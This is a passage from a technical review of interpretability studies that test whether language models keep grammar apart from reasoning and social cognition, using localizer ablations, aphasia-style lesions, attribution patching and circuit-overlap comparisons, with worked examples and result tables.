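Kryvosheieva and colleagues used the same statistic with a much narrower contrast, between grammatical and ungrammatical versions of the same sentence. They tested 67 rules of English grammar in seven models. The two versions differ by very little, so subject matter and odd tokens cannot explain much of the result. For each rule, they selected units using half of the sentence pairs and tested the model on the other half. Ablating the selected 1% of units lowered accuracy by 7.61%, compared with 1.68% for random units.

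They also checked whether the localizer picks out outliers regardless of the contrast. They took only grammatical sentences, labelled a random half "ungrammatical", and selected units separately on two halves of the data. If the localizer always picked outliers, the two selections would have been similar. The selections overlapped by 1.03%, against 1% expected by chance, whereas selections for real rules overlapped by 63% to 95%. This rules out the simplest version of the objection, but the localizer could still select an outlier like the one in the table, whose activation does differ slightly between the two conditions.

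In their second check, a form of mean ablation, Kryvosheieva and colleagues replaced all the selected units with a single number, the average over every unit in every layer. This lowered performance by 7.88%, compared with 5.82% for random units, so the gap shrank from about six points to two. The smaller gap is not good evidence for the outlier objection, because the average was almost zero in five of the seven models. An outlier with a usual value of 204 would still have dropped to nearly zero. The objection therefore remains open for their units as well as for the original ones.

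The gap between selected and random units also depends on how many are switched off. With 0.5% of units switched off, the losses were 5.34% for selected units and 0.97% for random ones. With 5%, they were 15.17% and 12.72%, so switching off random units did nearly as much harm.

Their other results suggest that models don't have a single set of units for grammar. No unit in any model was among the top 1% for all 67 rules, and most rules relied on largely different units. Agreement rules were the main exception. For example, units for subject-verb agreement overlapped by 23% with those for other kinds of agreement, but only 7% with those for the remaining rules.

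Agreement units also overlapped across languages to varying degrees. In Gemma 3 4B, the average overlap with English was 10% for Russian and 2% for Chinese. For subject-verb agreement alone, Czech and Serbo-Croatian shared 72% of their units, while Tamil and Breton shared none. Across 57 languages, those with more similar syntax tended to share more units (correlation 0.46). Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues found the same trend with a different method in their 2026 study of up to 15 languages.

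The agreement units may not be purely grammatical. Kryvosheieva and colleagues made a second set of sentence pairs by replacing a noun or verb with another of similar length and frequency, which changed the meaning but kept the grammar intact. The units that responded to these swaps overlapped with the agreement units by 13.33%. The researchers emphasise that this is lower than the 15% to 23% overlap between different kinds of agreement. But it is higher than the 6% to 8% overlap between agreement and other grammatical rules. Some of these units may therefore respond to any word that does not fit its context, whether because of its number or its meaning.

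### Later tests of the other localizers

Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, repeated the tests of reasoning and theory of mind on a larger scale. They used 11 language models and 5 vision-language models, with 3 to 90 billion parameters, and three benchmarks for each ability. They ablated the top 1% of units, the bottom 1%, or a random 1%, and averaged the results for random units over 15 draws.

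Ablating the top units did not do significantly more harm than the controls on any of the six benchmarks. On MATH, ablating the bottom units did significantly more harm than ablating the top ones. On all three social benchmarks, the units chosen by the arithmetic localizer mattered more for theory of mind than those chosen by the theory-of-mind localizer. Jamaa and colleagues, who include two of the researchers behind the original method, conclude that such contrasts may not find the units that cause the behaviour.

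The choice of contrast may be part of the problem. The localizer subtracts activity on easy sums from activity on hard ones, so it would miss a unit that every addition depends on, because that unit would be equally active in both conditions. The remaining difference may reflect longer numbers or general difficulty. Jamaa and colleagues suggest adding multiplication, division, logic puzzles and memory tasks, as well as more varied social stories.

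Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) followed the second suggestion in *On Emergent Social World Models*. They built localizers from 1,400 items, most of them about beliefs, desires, moral responsibility or what a speaker means, whereas AlKhamissi and colleagues had used 20 stories. Some pairs of target and control questions were very closely matched. In one pair, a computer glitch reduces Nora's offer to Ben from 10 euros to 1, and Ben rejects it. The target question is what Ben believes about Nora, and the control question is how much money Ben will have. The story is identical, so the questions differ almost entirely in whether the model has to consider a belief.

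Tsvilodub and colleagues switched off the selected units in 20 models and measured the effect on theory of mind and on *pragmatics*, which is working out what a speaker means beyond the literal words. Performance on both fell more than when they switched off the same number of the least responsive units. They take this as suggestive evidence that models use some of the same units for both skills.

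Little of the effect is specific to the selected units. In the researchers' statistical model, ablating these units had an effect of 0.25 on theory of mind and 0.30 on pragmatics, only 0.06 and 0.07 more than ablating the control units. Ablating the control units, which were chosen for not responding, therefore caused about three quarters as much damage. The excess was clear or marginal for only three of the eight localizers. The control also does little to answer the outlier objection, because the least responsive units may not have activations of similar size, and the researchers always set units to zero.

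The important comparison for separating language from thought is with general language ability. Tsvilodub and colleagues found no reliable loss on two benchmarks, BLiMP and a test of whether one sentence follows from another. But the estimated effect was 0.13, with an interval from −0.10 to 0.35, which includes losses as large as those in theory of mind. They also could not show that pragmatics declined more than general language ability. The ablations also harmed *entity tracking*, the ability to follow where things are as a story unfolds. This ability would help a model with stories about misplaced keys even if it had no concept of belief.

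### Damaged models and people with aphasia

Some researchers compare the kinds of mistakes damaged models make with those of people with aphasia, rather than scoring the models on benchmarks. If a model separates grammar from meaning, as the classic aphasia syndromes seem to, damage in some places should produce broken grammar and damage in others fluent nonsense.

Roll and colleagues damaged each weight matrix in five models of about 1 billion parameters, one layer at a time, by setting between a quarter and all of its weights to zero. They collected 112,426 outputs from the damaged models and used a larger language model to check each one for symptoms from a clinical checklist adapted to text. They used the same method to check 6,000 transcripts from AphasiaBank, a database of speech from people with and without aphasia.

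The symptoms varied with depth:

| Symptoms | Where damage caused them most |
|---|---|
| Missing function words and word endings, short and simplified sentences | The earliest layers |
| Unclear meaning, invented words, wrong word for the thing meant | The first half |
| False starts, halting phrases, errors resembling slips of sound | About 60% of the way through |

Damage beyond about 70% of the way through the model had almost no effect. Earlier damage impaired grammar and meaning, while later damage impaired fluency, which surprised Roll and colleagues. They suggest that later layers may deal with how to put the text into words because they are nearer to the output. The results do not clearly place grammar and meaning in separate parts of the model, since damage to its first half affected both. The results may also depend on model size, as removing a matrix from a single layer of a model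 with 7 billion parameters produced no detectable symptoms.

Damage to the MLPs made the text vaguer, more formulaic and more likely to drift off topic, while damage to attention had relatively more effect on fluency and sound-like errors. This difference was reliable across models, but small next to the differences between models and people:

| Symptom | AphasiaBank | Language models |
|---|---|---|
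| Unclear meaning | 45.2% | 14.4% |
| Trouble finding words | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Empty speech | 14.1% | 0.2% |
| Repetition loops | 10.9% | 43.4% |
| Off-topic answers | 31.6% | 39.4% |

The first column includes some healthy speakers and the second includes some undamaged models, but neither explains gaps this wide. Some of the difference in repetition may arise because the models always generated the most probable next token, which encourages loops.

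In a smaller set of texts that clinicians had labelled, 33 pairs of symptoms tended to occur together in human speech, but only three did in the models' outputs. None of the 255 model samples fitted a classic syndrome, compared with 50 of the 306 human samples. Roll and colleagues conclude that the symptoms of aphasia depend on how the human brain is organised, and are not an inevitable result of damaging any system that processes language.

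Studies of picture naming are more favourable to the comparison, but they find a different order of symptoms across layers. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes work by Yang and colleagues, in which damage to early layers of multimodal models stopped them from answering, damage to middle layers produced errors of meaning, and damage to late layers produced invented words. Roll and colleagues found invented words mainly after damage to the first half of the layers. The models and tasks differed, so there may be no general relationship between the depth of damage and the symptom. In the November 2026 study of picture naming, the damaged models' errors matched those of individual patients, but random damage produced an equally good match. A good match to a patient is therefore not evidence that the damaged units are specialised for language.

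*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models*, from October 2026, took the opposite approach and searched for damage that produces a chosen syndrome. The targets included Broca's aphasia, in which speech is halting and ungrammatical, and Wernicke's aphasia, in which it is fluent but makes little sense. The researchers trained a classifier on transcripts of people retelling *Cinderella* or explaining how to make a sandwich. They then ablated a model's attention heads until the classifier labeled its responses to the same tasks as the target syndrome, and restored every head whose ablation wasn't needed.

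This worked for Broca's aphasia in 15 of 22 combinations of model and task, and for Wernicke's in 17. With 101 attention heads switched off, Llama 2 13B began its story with "to tell a tale of Ct.. to tell me." It still answered "yes" when asked whether it knew *Cinderella*. That is weak evidence that it knew the story, though the result resembles a patient who still knows a story but has lost the words to tell it.

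The Broca and Wernicke lesions for the same model and task typically shared 54% of the heads in the smaller lesion, three times as many as expected by chance overall. Removing a head that made the text more like Broca's aphasia usually made it more like Wernicke's too, with a typical correlation of 0.93 between the two effects. This suggests that the models don't have some heads for grammar and others for meaning, because the two syndromes should then have required different lesions.

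The syndromes also rarely carried over to new prompts, where the damaged models still wrote poorly but only 1 of 184 answers showed the intended syndrome. An extensive search can find a set of heads that produces almost any pattern on one prompt. The damage extended beyond language. On multiple-choice questions about general facts and world history, the typical lesion reduced the probability of the correct answer to about 41% of its normal value.

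Adding a direction to the residual stream was more successful. The researchers subtracted the average state for transcripts of healthy speakers from the average for people with one type of aphasia, and added the difference while an undamaged model generated text. On new prompts, at least one of two experts recognised the intended syndrome in about 64% of the answers that were not simply scrambled. But the directions came from many transcripts of these syndromes, so the model may have been imitating a style of speech rather than losing an ability. The directions for the two syndromes were also very similar, with a typical cosine of 0.79 to 0.90 (1 means identical).

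The researchers describe models as functionally analogous to brains because both are highly entangled yet vulnerable to local damage. However, they use the syndromes only to classify failures and do not match parts of a model to Broca's or Wernicke's area. Roll and colleagues are more sceptical of the analogy, but both groups agree that failures resembling a syndrome do not show that a model has a corresponding module.

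## Comparing the circuits used for grammar and for reasoning

Circuit studies select parts of a model by their effect on its answer, whereas a localizer selects units only by how they respond. Three circuit studies compared grammar with reasoning, and their results seem to conflict. Hanna and colleagues found no unified circuit for language, while Han and colleagues found largely separate neurons for language and for three kinds of reasoning. In *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) found a separation between grammar and arithmetic in models about as small as those Hanna and colleagues used.

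### Attribution patching

Activation patching tests one component at a time, so a complete search needs a separate run for every part of the model. That quickly becomes expensive. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, counted 80,581 connections between components in Pythia-410m, which is a small model. *Attribution patching* instead estimates all the effects at once, from one run on each of two inputs and one calculation of gradients. For a neuron with activation *z* on the original input and *z*′ on an altered one,

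score = (*z* − *z*′) · *g*

Here *g* is the gradient, the rate at which the model's preference for the right answer changes with the neuron's activation. Suppose the original input is "The keys on the cabinet", the altered one is "The key on the cabinet", and the preference is the model's score for *are* minus its score for *is*. Here are three invented neurons:

| Neuron | Original | Altered | Gradient | Score |
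|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| B | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 204 | 204 | 0.5 | 0 |

Giving neuron A its activation from the altered input should weaken the preference for *are* by about 1. Neuron B responds strongly to the plural but has no influence on the verb. Neuron C is the kind of outlier that could mislead a localizer, but it scores zero because its activation is the same for both inputs.

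The estimate assumes that the effect is linear. Suppose the preference rises one-for-one with a neuron's activation until the activation reaches 1, then stays constant. If the activation falls from 3 to 0, the preference falls by 1, but the gradient at 3 is zero, so the neuron's score is zero. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), which applied the method to the connections between components, notes that it fails where the gradient vanishes. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes the usual remedy, *integrated gradients*, which averages the gradient over points between the two inputs. In the example, the gradient is 1 for a third of the way and 0 for the rest, so the average is 1/3 and the score is 3 · 1/3 = 1, which equals the actual fall in the preference.

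Hanna et al. and Kisako et al. used integrated gradients to score *edges*, the connections that carry one component's output to a later component. Han et al. used the simpler formula to score individual MLP neurons.

### Overlap and transfer

To build a circuit, a researcher ranks the edges by the size of their scores and keeps the highest. The next step is to test whether the circuit is sufficient for the task. The edges in the circuit carry activations from the original input, and all the others carry activations from the altered one. The circuit's *faithfulness* is

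*F* = (*m*_C − *m*_∅) / (*m* − *m*_∅)

where *m* is the intact model's preference for the right answer, *m*_C is the preference with only the circuit preserved, and *m*_∅ is the preference when the whole model runs on the altered input.

Suppose the model prefers *are* by 4 on the original input and *is* by 4 on the altered one, so *m* = 4 and *m*_∅ = −4. If the circuit alone gives a preference of 3, its faithfulness is 7/8, or about 0.88. A faithfulness of 0.5 means the circuit alone gives no preference (*m*_C = 0). Faithfulness can exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out parts of the model that work against the right answer.

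Researchers can compare the circuits for two tasks in two ways. *Overlap*, or intersection over union, works as it did for sparse features. If two circuits have 100 edges each and share 20, they contain 180 different edges, so their overlap is 20/180, or 0.11. *Cross-task faithfulness* measures how well the circuit for one task performs another. For example, a researcher could preserve only the agreement circuit while the model chooses between *he* and *she*.

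Overlap and faithfulness can disagree because overlap counts every edge equally. The overlap is 0.11 whether the 20 shared edges have a large or small effect on the choice of pronoun. If the effect is large, the agreement circuit might produce a preference of 2 on the pronoun task, for a faithfulness of 0.75. If it is small, the preference might be −3.6, for a faithfulness of 0.05.

### Ten tasks without a common language circuit

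Hanna and colleagues chose five formal and five functional tasks and found circuits for them in five models. The formal tasks were subject-verb agreement, gendered pronouns, words such as *ever* that need a negative context, plurals of invented words, and *hypernymy*, which means naming the category that something belongs to. In the functional tasks, the model had to work out who received an object, track the contents of boxes, recall the colours of objects, choose a later year, or name a country's capital. For each task they took the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 85%, which contained on average between 0.71% and 3.00% of the model's edges. These are the medians across pairs of tasks:

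| Pair of tasks | Overlap | Cross-task faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Two formal tasks | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Two functional tasks | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 in one direction, 0.05 in the other |

The formal circuits overlapped barely more with each other than with the functional circuits. They should have overlapped heavily with each other if the models had something like the brain's language network. Circuits overlapped substantially only when their tasks resembled each other in other ways. The circuits for naming a country's capital and naming a capital's country had an overlap of 0.43, and those for the three tasks about people and objects in a described situation averaged 0.27.

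Cross-task faithfulness gave a clearer division. When Hanna and colleagues grouped tasks by which circuits could perform them, one cluster contained all five formal tasks and no functional ones. The division was even clearer when they built circuits from whole components, or single numbers in the components' outputs, instead of edges. They argue that cross-task faithfulness is a good measure of similarity because it gives more weight to the parts that matter most.

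Still, a median of 0.11 means that a typical circuit for one formal task recovers only about a ninth of the model's performance on another, so the formal tasks are better described as related than as sharing a single mechanism. Cross-task faithfulness scores can also be too high, since a circuit may score well by omitting parts of the model that oppose the right answer.

Every circuit included every MLP block, and most of the edges shared by all tasks connected one MLP to another, at every depth. Removing these shared edges cut the circuits to half their size or less, but reduced the median overlap only from 0.11 to 0.10. The function of this "MLP backbone" is unknown.

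### Separate neurons in larger models

Han and colleagues used 46 tasks and six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They sorted the tasks into four domains by the brain network each task should engage: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task, they selected the 0.1% of MLP neurons with the highest positive scores at the last token before the answer.

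Tasks in the same domain had an average overlap of 12.9%, compared with 3.0% for tasks in different domains. These are raw figures, since the researchers normalised the overlaps only to draw a diagram. When an algorithm grouped the tasks by overlap alone, its groups nearly matched the four domains.

The researchers then tested the neurons by ablation. They selected neurons using one task, ran the model on another, and gave those neurons the activations they would have had on an altered version of the second task. Accuracy fell by 25.9 points on average when both tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 when they did not. This table shows the results by domain, with losses in percentage points:

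| Domain | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Loss on other tasks in the domain | Loss in other domains | Loss when other domains' neurons are ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

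The first row shows a double dissociation, in which ablating the neurons for either language or reasoning tasks hardly affected the other kind of task. The evidence for a separate social domain is much weaker, since neither comparison of its ablation effects was statistically significant.

Han and colleagues also asked Qwen2.5 32B how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature. When they ablated the model's language neurons, it made errors of grammar and word form but still answered that the heated band would pull back more weakly. It wrote grammatically when they ablated its physical-reasoning neurons instead, but concluded that the heated band would return more closely to its original length. This is only one example, and it required ablating 5% of neurons instead of 0.1%.

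One proposed explanation is that models develop separate neurons for grammar and reasoning because mixing the two kinds of computation would cause interference, both during training and when the model processes text. In brains, specialisation might instead save energy. But training does not penalise a model for having many active neurons, so saving energy cannot be the only cause of specialisation. The experiments do not test the interference explanation.

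### The same sums in different notation

Tasks in one domain often share wording or symbols, which might make their circuits overlap. Kisako and colleagues controlled for this by varying notation and instruction separately. In their 2025 study, a probe had perfectly distinguished equations written in digits from equations spelled out in words. In the later study, they asked whether the same circuit could solve both.

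One task was to calculate sums such as "2 \* 1 + 3", and a second gave the same sums in words. A third task used the same expressions but told the model to write them out in words without calculating anything. They compared these with agreement, gendered pronouns and hypernymy. The table gives the faithfulness of some of the circuits in Qwen3 8B, each containing 2.5% of the model's edges:

| Circuit taken from | Sums in digits | Sums in words | Writing sums out | Agreement | Pronouns |
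|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums in digits | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.40 | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| Sums in words | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.57 | −0.01 | 0.03 |
| Writing sums out | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Agreement | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 1.13 | 0.48 |
| Pronouns | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 1.01 |

On sums written in words, the circuit for sums in digits performed almost as well as the circuit for sums in words, and the reverse was also true. The two circuits also had relatively high overlap. They could not have transferred like this if they relied on recognising digits or the word *plus*.

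The instruction mattered more, although the evidence is uneven. The circuit for sums in digits reached only 0.40 on writing sums out, where that task's own circuit reached 0.98. But the circuit for writing sums out reached 0.48 on sums in digits, not far below the 0.60 that the digit circuit reached. Kisako and colleagues think the fixed circuit size of 2.5% included edges that the easier task did not need. When they used the smallest circuit with a faithfulness above 0.85 for each task, this transfer shrank and the division between arithmetic and language became clearer.

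The arithmetic circuits were useless for agreement and pronouns, whereas the grammar circuits had a faithfulness of 0.24 on sums. Mixing activations from two different sums may have produced this score by making the model less certain, without the grammar circuits recovering a quarter of its performance. Both sums in a pair come from the same set, so the model should favour each answer about equally strongly on its own input, and a faithfulness of 0.5 means roughly no preference. At 0.24, the model still favours the answer to the altered sum about half as strongly as it would without the circuit.

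By the same calculation, the arithmetic circuit's score of 0.60 on its own task means it favours the right answer only about a fifth as strongly as the intact model. The version with faithfulness above 0.85 is therefore better evidence. Kisako and colleagues warn that apparent transfer is hard to interpret without the absolute scores.

The separation was less consistent in other models. In Llama 3.1 8B, the circuit for sums in digits reached 0.25 on agreement, and the agreement circuit reached the same level on those sums. The circuit for writing sums out reached 0.64 on a task about sentence structure, compared with only 0.75 for that task's own circuit. Both tasks require the model to pick out something from the prompt and write it in the answer, so they may share a copying mechanism.

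The task about sentence structure was part of a test of whether grammar and arithmetic share a parser. Sentences and sums both have nested parts. In "many students study", *many* goes with *students*, just as the 2 goes with the 5 in "6 + 2 \* 5". Kisako and colleagues asked the model for the head word of the lowest group in a short sentence, and for the first term to calculate in a sum. In Qwen3 8B, the sentence circuit scored 0.69 on sentences but 0.18 on sums, and the sum circuit scored 0.57 on sums but 0.14 on sentences.

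This is evidence against a shared circuit for these two tasks, but neither task clearly needs a parser. Kisako and colleagues scored only the first token, so a model could solve the arithmetic task by finding the number before the multiplication sign. It could solve the grammar task by finding a word such as *many* or *often* and choosing the word it modifies. The circuit for choosing the first term also transferred poorly to calculating whole sums. Kisako and colleagues suggest that the models may not work through a sum step by step, in which case they would have no arithmetic parser to reuse for grammar.

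### Why the overlaps differ

In Mistral Small, the smallest of Han and colleagues' models, the top 0.1% of MLP neurons is 1,311 out of about 1.3 million. Two random selections of that size would share one or two neurons, an overlap of about 0.05%. The average overlap in this model was 11.1% (roughly 260 shared neurons) for tasks within a domain and 3.2% (roughly 80) for tasks from different domains. Tasks from different domains therefore use mostly different neurons, but they still share about 60 times as many as expected by chance.

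Hanna and colleagues' overlaps of 0.11 to 0.15 are also well above the roughly 0.004 to 0.015 expected by chance for circuits of their size. But chance is a low standard, because some parts of a model influence almost every answer, and even two unrelated tasks would probably share them.

The cutoff could explain much of the disagreement. Han and colleagues repeated their comparison with larger and smaller selections of neurons (the chance levels are for random sets of the same size):

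| Neurons selected | Overlap within domains | Overlap across domains | Ratio | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 5.4 | 0.03% |
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 4.3 | 0.05% |
| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 2.1 | 0.5% |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 1.4 | 2.6% |

At 5%, the overlaps are close to the 0.15 and 0.11 that Hanna and colleagues found for formal tasks. The match is partly a coincidence, because Han and colleagues counted neurons while Hanna and colleagues counted edges. But the trend makes sense, because Hanna and colleagues kept adding edges until a circuit could perform the task almost by itself, which brings in many parts with small effects. Han and colleagues kept only the strongest neurons, whether or not those could perform the task alone. A model could have specialised neurons at the top of the ranking and general-purpose ones below. Results from Qwen2.5 32B fit this, since ablating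 5% of neurons lowered performance by 43.0 points within a domain and 16.6 points across domains.

The results probably also depend on which parts of the model are compared. If every circuit includes every MLP block, comparing blocks cannot show that two tasks use different neurons inside them. Hanna and colleagues also compared smaller units and still found low overlap everywhere. However, their "neurons" were single numbers in the output of a head or an MLP, and each of those numbers combines the contributions of thousands of the neurons that Han and colleagues scored.

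Model size is a less likely explanation. Among the six larger models, the ratio of within-domain to cross-domain overlap shows no clear trend with size. It was 3.5 at both 24 and 70 billion parameters, 5.9 in one of the two models with 32 billion, and 4.3 at 123 billion. Kisako and colleagues also found a separation in models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The direct test would be to apply Han and colleagues' exact method to Hanna and colleagues' models, which nobody has done yet.

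The choice of tasks in Han and colleagues' larger study also favours a clean result. Five of their eight language tasks depend on singular and plural: three on matching a noun to *this* or *these*, one on matching a verb to its subject, and one on inflecting invented words. Kryvosheieva and colleagues had already found that different kinds of agreement share units, while most other rules of grammar do not. The "language neurons" may therefore be largely neurons for grammatical number. Only two of Hanna and colleagues' five formal tasks depend on number, so the low overlap they found among those tasks is less surprising. Han and colleagues' reasoning tasks are also similar to one another, since nine of the 20 formal-reasoning tasks are arithmetic and four of those are versions of addition and subtraction.

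### Different circuits with the same function

Two circuits that do the same thing may also have low overlap. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, using a different search method that removes edges one at a time. The task was always to copy a word from earlier in a sequence, and only how common the words were varied. The circuits for rare and common words had different edges, but they also worked well on words of other frequencies. In the four larger models, a core of edges shared across most frequencies recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. A smaller test with subject-verb agreement showed the same pattern.

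They call this "phantom specialization". If a model has several routes that can each perform the task, small differences in the data determine which one the search keeps. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to follow two rules with different components, and the tests detected the separate mechanisms.

Circuit searches can find different circuits even for the same task. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, repeated searches on resampled data, including data for subject-verb agreement, and found that small changes to the data or settings could produce very different circuits. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that different sentence templates for one task also activate distinct circuits. A fair comparison for the overlap of 0.15 between two grammatical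 tasks would therefore be the overlap between two circuits found for the same task using different examples. None of the three studies comparing grammar with reasoning reports that same-task overlap. The capitals and countries tasks give a rough idea of it, since they are nearly identical and their circuits have an overlap of 0.43, far short of 1.

Kisako and colleagues accept that low overlap need not mean independent mechanisms. Poor transfer is better evidence of separation, and the three studies agree more closely on it. Grammar circuits contribute little to reasoning tasks, and vice versa, whether researchers preserve a circuit or ablate its strongest neurons. Phantom specialization cannot explain this, because circuits with the same function should transfer.

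### What minimal pairs leave out

All three studies score a component by how much its activation differs between two nearly identical inputs. This misses components that do the same thing on both inputs, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. With the prompts "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of", patching finds components that distinguish Merkel from Biden, but not those that recognise a political leader or determine that the answer should be a country.

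The same applies to reading. The model has to recognise a sum in both "86 + 15" and "86 + 16", and it has to work out the same grammatical structure in both "Ali just won the competition" and "Ali just lost the competition". A neuron that does this has nearly the same activation for both inputs, so its score is near zero however much the model depends on it. The model could therefore use all its neurons for understanding sentences in reasoning tasks without any of them appearing in the circuits for those tasks.

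Testing whether a circuit is sufficient does not solve the problem, because the edges outside the circuit carry activations from the altered input instead of being switched off. When a 1% circuit for agreement succeeds, the rest of the model has still processed "The key on the cabinet". The circuit is sufficient to change the answer from *is* to *are*, but it could not process the sentence by itself.

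This also weakens Hanna and colleagues' check of whether functional circuits overlap with formal ones because the functional tasks are posed in words. They found that functional circuits did not generally contain the formal ones. For tasks without sentences, such as "25 + 3 =" and repeating random tokens, the average overlap with formal tasks was still 0.09. These results show that the measured overlap does not come from reading sentences, but minimal pairs would have cancelled out most of the processing used for reading before the researchers measured any overlap.

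Han and colleagues scored MLP neurons only at the last token, which further limits what their method can detect. A model does much of its processing of *keys* at that word, and attention heads then carry the result to later tokens. Han and colleagues found language neurons in the early layers, where the other domains had few, and suggest that the model parses the input before it reasons. A simpler possible explanation is that in several of their language tasks, the word that changes comes directly before the answer, as in "Some customers know these", so its effect is present at the last token from the first layer onwards.

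They ran several controls, and these answer other objections better than this one. In Qwen2.5 32B, they replaced the selected neurons' activations with an average or with zero, which also removes whatever the neurons contribute to both inputs:

| Replacement value | Language neurons: loss on language | Language neurons: loss in other domains | Other domains' neurons: loss on language |
|---|---|---|---|
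| From the altered input | 19.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Average | 6.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Zero | 8.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

If the language neurons also helped the model to read problems, averaging or zeroing them should have damaged reasoning. It hardly did, so the selected neurons are not needed for much else. But the researchers selected them using minimal pairs, which excluded any neurons that process the text in the same way for both inputs. No method of ablating the selected neurons can show what the excluded ones do.

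The second control was GPT-2 small, which could do the language tasks but failed at reasoning, usually because it ranked the same answer higher in both versions of a problem. The three reasoning domains did not separate in GPT-2, so the data and method do not automatically produce that separation. The language tasks still separated from the rest, but they are also the only tasks GPT-2 can do, so the control is least informative about this separation, which matters most here.

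The third set of controls tested whether the domains differ only in subject matter. Han and colleagues compared the prompts by their vocabulary and by several measures of meaning. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the four domains and 0 is chance, grouping tasks by shared neurons scored 0.78, while grouping them by the best measure of meaning scored 0.39. Tasks in the same domain also shared more neurons than their similarity in meaning predicted. These results are good evidence that the domains differ in more than subject matter, but they do not address processing that all the prompts have in common.

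The ablations suggest that such processing exists. Without its language neurons, a model lost less than half a point on problems in other domains, many of them posed in English sentences, so it must still have understood the questions. The neurons that Han and colleagues ablated are therefore closer to a mechanism for choosing the right grammatical form or word than to the brain's whole language network, which people need for comprehension.

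Different altered inputs could test the missing part. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow changes for exploring a model, and a wide variety of changes for confirming that a circuit is complete. A researcher could replace a word problem with scrambled words or an unrelated sentence, so that the comparison also included how the model reads the problem. If the circuit for solving the problem then included much of the circuit for grammar, the two abilities would share more than current studies can detect.

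### Is hypernymy a language task?

Of the tasks, hypernymy comes closest to testing knowledge of a concept. Completing "sapphires, and other" with *gems* requires information about what sapphires are. Hanna and colleagues class the task as formal competence because it concerns word meaning, and Han and colleagues likewise place it in the language domain. But Mahowald and colleagues count general conceptual knowledge as functional, so knowledge that a sapphire is a gem could be formal or functional.

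The evidence from circuits is mixed on whether hypernymy groups with grammar or with the functional tasks. In Hanna and colleagues' comparison of edges, hypernymy grouped with the functional tasks about people and objects when they measured overlap, but with grammar when they measured cross-task faithfulness. In Kisako and colleagues' results for Qwen3 8B, the pronoun circuit scored 0.53 on hypernymy, but the hypernymy circuit scored only 0.08 on pronouns and 0.07 on agreement. The hypernymy circuit scored higher on sums, at 0.29, but at that level the model still favours the wrong answer.

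One explanation for the lopsided result is that choosing between *he* and *she* after "The mother cried because" also requires knowing what "mother" means. The pronoun circuit may include parts that retrieve a noun's meaning, which would also help with hypernymy examples such as the one about sapphires, while the hypernymy circuit lacks the parts that select a pronoun. If so, the two tasks share some access to meaning, and the label "language" covers both grammar and part of the model's conceptual knowledge.

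Han and colleagues' averages cannot show whether hypernymy belongs with the other language tasks. Hypernymy is one of eight tasks in the language domain and enters only 14 of its 56 ablations, so the average would still show a strong language domain if hypernymy belonged elsewhere. Their result is therefore much better evidence that grammatical form is separate from reasoning than that concepts are separate from language.

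A model that accepts images would allow a more direct test. If the circuit that links the word *sapphires* to gems also worked for a photograph of a sapphire, it would be hard to describe that circuit as knowledge of a word alone.

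## Training experiments: when shared representations form

Ablation, patching and circuit comparison can show how a trained model is organised, but not why training organised it that way. For example, the middle layers of Llama 2 may lean towards English because most of its training text is English. But English also differs from Chinese in its script, in how the tokenizer splits its words, and in what people write about, and these differences could also contribute. Körner and colleagues patched concepts at successive *checkpoints* of EuroLLM, which are copies of the model saved during training. This can show when a shared concept space appears, but not which property of the data produced it.

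To identify a cause, researchers have to train several models that differ in one respect. Doing this with commercial models would cost too much, so they use small models, sometimes with invented languages.

### Two invented languages

Language models sometimes make up an answer in one language even though they learned the fact in another. To find out why, Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers in *Beyond the Rosetta Stone* on sentences that each give the city or year of an imaginary person's birth or death. Most of the models had six layers and about 2 million parameters.

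The researchers created two languages by filling sentence templates with random tokens. In one dataset, both of these sentences mean that Aaliyah Anderson was born in Sheffield:

- Language 0: 1922 cel 117 Aaliyah Anderson top Barcel Sheffield
- Language 1: Aaliyah Anderson hat Aust meet V from Wh Sheffield

The languages had no tokens in common except the names, cities and years. The share of *parallel* facts, which the training data gave in both languages, ranged from 0% to 30%. The researchers tested the models on the other facts, which appeared in only one language. They asked for each fact in the language it appeared in, using a template that training had left out for that fact, and in the other language. The models scored above 99% in the same language and between 40% and 100% in the other.

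### An early split that lasts

Blum and colleagues then examined the residual stream at the token just before the answer. They measured how far a model treats the two languages alike with a *language unification score*:

score = (similarity of a fact's states across languages) / (similarity of its states across wordings in one language)

If the average similarity is 0.6 across languages and 0.9 within one language, the score is 0.67. A model whose states do not depend on the language scores about 1. An untrained model also scores about 1 because it has not yet separated anything, so the score means little until the model has learned the facts.

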